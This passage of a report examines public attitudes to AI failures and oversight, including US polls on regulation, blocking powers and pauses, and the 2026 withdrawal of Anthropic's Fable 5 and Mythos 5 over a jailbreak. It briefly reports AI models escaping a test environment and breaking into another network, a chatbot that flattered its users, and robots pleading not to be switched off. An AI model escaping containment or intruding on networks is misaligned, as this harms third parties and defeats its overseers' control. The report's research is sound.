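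Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see AI systems as an unfamiliar group whose members are all much alike, while they see other humans as individuals. They don't think a general dislike of algorithms explains it. If one official makes a mistake, people can imagine that the next may be more careful, but they have less reason to expect that of another program.

*The AI Double Standard* (2024) found something similar with chatbots. In the first of its two experiments, 720 people read about an immoral act by either a chatbot or a human assistant. They then thought worse of the wrongdoer and of all chatbots or all human assistants, depending on which they had read about. They also saw that group as less deserving of moral concern, so a chatbot's misbehaviour might reduce people's sympathy for other chatbots as well as their trust in them. However, the researchers concluded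 from an asymmetry in the results that people judge AIs more harshly than humans when one of them does wrong.

Generalising from one AI to another is often reasonable because two chatbots, unlike two human clerks, may share a model, a supplier or much of their training data. Bing Chat ran on a model from OpenAI, so someone who distrusted ChatGPT after reading about Bing Chat's Sydney persona had some reason to. Generalising is less reasonable between systems that have little in common, such as a companion app and a program that detects benefit fraud. An experiment could test whether people make this distinction by telling them which systems are related.

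Regular users evidently make finer distinctions than participants who read about an unfamiliar system. Supporters of GPT-4o stayed loyal to it and disliked its successors, although the same company had made them all. The experiments are probably a better guide to how a scandal affects people who rarely use chatbots than to how it affects regular users.

### From ten minutes in a laboratory to months of use

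In the experiments with pleading robots, participants decided whether to switch off a robot right in front of them. When Soulmate closed or OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the company made the decision, and users could only watch or protest. The experiments are closer to cases where users delete their own companions. Some of these users set themselves rules against "one last message". A plea at that moment could well delay users, but the robot experiments give no reliable estimate of how many, because a chatbot on a phone is easier to ignore than a robot on the table.

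Knowing a machine for longer might strengthen or weaken the reaction. Someone who has confided in a companion for a year has more to lose than a student who has spent ten minutes with Nao. But the long-term user has probably seen the companion repeat itself, forget things and contradict itself, and may recognise a plea as another scripted line. None of Őrsi's participants had used a humanoid robot before, and about half mentioned surprise. Horstmann and colleagues wanted to know what happens when people switch a robot off after every conversation.

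Joo's participants read a few lines about who had built the AI and what it had done, and they had nothing at stake. Users of a real chatbot piece the events together over days from company statements, news reports and one another's posts. A small effect from reading one story might disappear among these influences, or it might grow if every headline describes the chatbot as having a personality.

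Research on real users has the opposite weakness. The Replika experiments recruited people with companions, but only asked them to imagine an update. Do and colleagues followed posts around real closures and changes, but the companies had decided who lost what, and often announced several changes together. Taking companions away from randomly chosen users would be cruel. A company that had already decided to retire a chatbot could still vary the explanation it gave. It could send some users a plain account of what would happen to the model and others a farewell in the character's voice, then ask both groups whom they blamed and how they were coping.

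## Surveys on public support for AI oversight

National surveys are better than posts or laboratory experiments for estimating how many people want companies or governments to supervise AI, because pollsters try to reach a cross-section of the public, including people who have never posted about a chatbot. In American polls from 2025 and 2026, large majorities supported safety testing and a power to block risky systems, but support for bans depended heavily on the alternative offered. The polls provide much less evidence about why people hold these views.

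The best surveys use probability panels, whose organisers choose at random whom to invite. Other pollsters use volunteers who have signed up to answer questions online, and weight the answers so that under-represented groups count for more. Weighting by age or education doesn't necessarily correct for differences in opinion. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared two samples for the AIMS survey of attitudes to AI, morality and sentience, one nationally representative and the other from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants. The Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex, but its members' attitudes to AI differed substantially from those of the national sample.

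### Support for rules in general

In a Gallup survey conducted between 25 April and 5 May 2025, 97% of Americans said AI safety and security should be subject to rules. Because that question is so general, the follow-up questions are more informative. In those, 54% said the US government should make the rules, and 53% said companies should agree on shared ones. Only 16% would let each company write its own. According to a memo from the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026), 80% wanted the government to maintain safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans.

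YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April, "Overall, do you think that artificial intelligence (AI) should be...?" Of these, 48% answered "much more regulated" and 27% "somewhat more regulated". Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in August, 59% favoured strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% favoured minimal regulation to promote innovation.

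People who want AI rules don't necessarily trust the government to make them. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults from its probability panel between 17 and 23 February. In its *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 63% said AI was moving too fast and 2% too slowly. But The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reported that 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans most trusted independent experts, outside government and the industry, to regulate AI. This may partly explain why outside testing is so popular.

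Competition with China makes the choice about regulation harder. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. The two results may be compatible, since someone can want strict rules and hope that they won't slow development much.

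### Testing, blocking, pausing and banning

"More regulation" could mean a published test report or a ban, so polls on particular measures are more useful. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults about several such measures on 18 and 19 June. An earlier Verasight poll, *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, had 1,509 respondents. Two advocacy groups, the Future of Life Institute (2025) and the AI Policy Institute (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026), also asked about stopping development.

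| Measure | Support | Pollster and date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests by independent experts before release | 72% | Gallup, April–May 2025 |
| Required review of the most powerful systems by outside evaluators | 89% | Verasight, June 2026 |
| Federal authority to block a system's release "if it is found to pose a risk" | 81% | Verasight, June 2026 |
| A temporary pause on AI that outperforms people at most tasks, until stronger rules exist | 67% | Verasight, July–August 2025 |
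| An immediate pause until developers prove AI safe | Just under two-thirds | Future of Life Institute, 2025 |
| A ban on more powerful systems, if the alternative is mandatory standards | 21% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
| A temporary ban, if the alternative is no regulation | 63% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |

The last two rows come from the same voters. Most preferred mandatory standards to a ban, but would accept a temporary ban over no rules. A poll that includes only a ban can therefore make the public seem keener on bans than it is. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, but people can oppose a project without wanting a law against it.

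The 81% support for a blocking power is also less solid than it looks. Verasight offered no "not sure" option on this question, but about a third of the same people chose that option when asked who should win safety disputes between the government and AI companies. Between 40% and 52% of each age group strongly supported the blocking power. The phrase "if it is found to pose a risk" doesn't specify who decides or how serious the risk must be, so each respondent could imagine a case in which blocking was clearly right.

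Blocking a release is also different from shutting down a system that people already use. Verasight found that 46% of respondents were very concerned, and 39% somewhat concerned, about AI acting in ways "humans can no longer control or shut down". These answers show that people want humans to be able to stop AI, but not which officials they would trust to do it or whether they would accept losing a chatbot they rely on.

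The wording probably also raised support for the pause. Verasight's question began "Some experts have proposed" and gave no argument against the idea. The AI Policy Institute (2026) included counterarguments in its main questions, and voters still preferred required review to voluntary review by nearly three to one. However, the institute is an advocacy group, and it chose which arguments voters heard.

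These figures all come from the United States and may not hold in Italy, which acted against ChatGPT and Replika, or in China, where new rules preceded the closure of Doubao's and Qwen's companion features.

### Protecting AI, and believing that it can feel

Some people want oversight to protect AI as well as people. In the AIMS survey's 2023 data, 71% agreed that sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel, would deserve respect, and 38% supported legal rights for it. But 69% supported a ban on sentient AI, and 63% a ban on AI smarter than humans.

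If the same people answered both questions, at least 40% thought both that sentient AI deserves respect and that nobody should build it (71 + 69 − 100 = 40). These views are compatible, since a person may want to prevent the creation of something that could suffer. Respondents may also just be frightened of sentient AI.

These questions mostly concern AI that might exist one day. In 2023, about one in five AIMS respondents thought that some AI was already sentient. That figure predates today's chatbots and covers AI in general, so it is a poor guide to how many people now think ChatGPT can feel. In a 2026 YouGov survey, 23% of respondents trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, but people can trust a program's decisions without thinking that it feels anything.

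We can't tell from these percentages whether people who believe AI has a mind want more oversight or less, but we can set a rough limit. Verasight found that 11% opposed making companies publish safety test results. If a fifth of the public believes that AI is sentient, then even if every opponent were a believer, 9 of every 20 believers would not oppose publication. Believers are therefore unlikely to be overwhelmingly against this form of oversight. They could still differ a great deal from everyone else on shutdowns, where a belief that AI can suffer would matter most.

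Any link between how people explain AI failures and which policies they support is an inference. None of Verasight's 17 questions, for example, is about what causes failures or whether chatbots have minds. Each explanation seems to point to a different remedy, but outside review is so popular that it must have many supporters among people with almost any explanation, including those who blame trolls. To test for a link, pollsters would have to ask the same people what caused a particular failure and whether they support each of several specific remedies.

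### How big a change has to be

Small differences between polls taken before and after an incident often reflect only sampling error. Suppose a pollster questions 1,000 randomly chosen adults and 50% want stricter rules. The margin of error at the 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000), or about 3.1 percentage points. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 voters, which had a margin of error of 3 points, 77% thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

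Suppose a chatbot causes a scandal, and a second poll of 1,000 people finds 52% support instead of 50%. Both results are uncertain, so the margin of error for the difference is larger, about 4.4 points (3.1 × √2). Even if nobody had changed their mind, two such polls would differ by two points or more over a third of the time, so a headline saying support "rose after the scandal" would not be justified.

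Weighting usually increases a poll's margin of error. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives a margin of 4.2 points for 1,007 likely voters, so the difference between two such polls would have a margin of nearly 6 points.

The margin of error also doesn't account for differences in question wording. In April, 75% of YouGov's respondents wanted more regulation, and in October 66% of Navigator Research's did. This nine-point gap is not good evidence that support fell, because Navigator's own figure had risen six points since December 2025. Comparing a pollster's results with its own earlier ones is much safer.

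### Opinion after well-known incidents

Americans have become more worried about AI. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in a Quinnipiac poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in about a year. According to Gallup (2026), the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good also rose, from 36% to 47%. Rutgers found that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

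Changes of this size are unlikely to be due to chance, but they can't be traced to one incident. During the year covered by Quinnipiac's polls, ChatGPT became too flattering, Grok praised Hitler and later produced sexualised images of children, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o twice. People were also worried about jobs and education, which have nothing to do with chatbots misbehaving. These questions measure mood, so a person could become more worried without changing their mind about regulation.

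Navigator's six-point rise is more relevant because it concerns regulation, but with a sample of about 1,000 and ordinary weighting, it would only just exceed the margin of error for comparing two polls. The rise also spans ten eventful months. A letter from members of the U.S. Senate (2026) describes one more incident from that period, in July, when OpenAI's models escaped their testing environment during an internal test and broke into another organisation's network without instructions to do so. Navigator's October figure can't separate the effect of this incident from the effects of other events.

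Two surveys overlapped with the government's forced withdrawal of two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) questioned 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. That rise was measured over five years, so it cannot be attributed to a withdrawal that had happened ten days earlier.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in February and March that 65% of respondents thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a second round, in which the center asked 1,320 people its core questions between 16 June and 19 July. Some people answered while the models were unavailable and others after one had returned to the public, which makes it hard to isolate the withdrawal's effect, even with identical questions.

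### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, explains that it was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use with some safeguards lifted. In Fable 5, filters sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

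On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, according to DW.

This case differed from most that chatbot users argue about because the chatbot had not insulted anyone or visibly changed. People had to explain an official decision with little information from the government, which never published the order. The government cited a jailbreak, a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, but disclosed no specific finding about national security.

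Some evidence supported a safety explanation. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* reports that a jailbreak seemed to be the reason, though the company said the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) relayed an unnamed person's claim to Semafor that officials also suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos 5. Outsiders couldn't check either account.

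Others saw a political motive. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) asked whether the order was retaliation, since Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. In the thread *Anthropic employees accuse Trump administration of targeting them* (thm, 2026) on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, one commenter replied that the government had simply taken Anthropic at its word about the danger. Another supposed that the company had lost its enthusiasm for regulation, and a third objected that "blocking one model is not regulation."

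A commenter in another thread, *US ban on Mythos is related to a jailbreak research* (maxloh, 2026), compared releasing such models to giving away missiles and reluctantly favoured government approval before release.

A third explanation was publicity. The blogger John Gruber (2026) called the episode "pantomime" and doubted that officials had done anything useful in the two weeks. He did not accuse Anthropic of collusion, but thought it had played along and gained "advertising no money could buy". The developer Sergei Parfenov, in *The Most Powerful Model on the Market Got Pulled by the Government*, found the timing "almost too clean to be real" and asked whether it was hype. A company can benefit from a ban without having arranged it, so the publicity is weak evidence of a plan.

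These are anecdotes, mostly from programmers and technology writers, so they can't show how common each explanation was. Verasight surveyed opinion on the dispute a week after the order but did not ask people why they thought the government had acted. When asked whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe, 30% of respondents chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation.

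Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) emphasises that twice as many people trusted the government as trusted Anthropic, but by far the most common answer was no opinion. People could also choose the government over Anthropic without trusting it, and Pew had found in February that most Americans did not trust the government to regulate AI. Republicans favoured the government by 38% to 9%, a wider gap than among the public as a whole, which may reflect who was president.

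Verasight also asked a general question about who should have the final say in safety disputes between the government and AI companies. Overall, 49% chose the government, 15% chose the companies, and 35% were unsure. Democrats and Republicans chose the government at similar rates, 53% and 52%. Respondents were more willing to answer this general question than to judge the specific case, and the parties also agreed on it more.

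### Favouring oversight but opposing a restriction

A person can want the government to be able to block dangerous AI and still think that it blocked the wrong model or did so unfairly. Anthropic said the government should have this power, under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but that this order did not meet that standard. The company had an obvious interest in saying so. Gruber, who had no model to sell, also wanted real oversight of frontier AI but thought the order was for show.

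Public support can also depend on who imposes a measure. In a Morning Consult poll published by the think tank ITIF (2026), 1,976 adults were asked in February 2026 about Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Among those who had heard of it, 50% thought the government was overreaching and 35% thought its action was necessary for national security. More Republicans called the action necessary (44%) than called it overreach (39%). But 56% of all respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute, so these opinions come from a minority who follow the news.

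Verasight ran a small experiment to test whether naming a politician changes support for a bill that would make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a publicly owned fund. A random half of respondents read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it, while the others read only that "a Senator" had. Support was 64% with his name and 69% without it, a gap small enough to be chance. Among Republicans, it was 48% with his name and 59% without it. The Republican result is based on fewer people, but it suggests that some would judge the same proposal differently depending on who made it.

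People who use a product also lose out when it is restricted, but the June withdrawal did not affect most of the people polled about it. Only half had heard of Claude. Of the 1,622 who had heard of at least one AI tool, 9% had used Claude in the past month. That is about 146 people, too few to measure users' opinions precisely, because the margin of error for a group that size is about 8 points even before weighting.

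The clearest example of users objecting to their own loss came two days before the government acted. Fortune (2026) reported complaints, including some from safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, about limits that the company itself had built into Fable 5 for AI research. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to have access to advanced models withdrawn "in an under the table fashion". He objected to the secrecy as well as the lost access. Many GPT-4o users had also objected to how OpenAI withdrew their model.

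Despite these examples, Navigator found majority support for more regulation even among AI's heaviest users and biggest fans, and Rutgers found that worry was widespread among daily users too. This is some evidence against a broad version of Naito's argument that attachment to chatbots leaves regulators less room to act. But heavy users may not be attached to any particular chatbot, and supporting "more regulation" doesn't mean agreeing to give one up.

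A better test would be to survey a chatbot's users while a government order makes it unavailable. Pollsters could give a random half of them the official reasons for the order, then ask everyone whether they support a power to block unsafe models and whether they support this use of it. If the reasons made little difference to the answers, users who opposed the order would probably be objecting to the loss of the chatbot. A large difference would suggest that the government could have won some of them over by explaining its decision.
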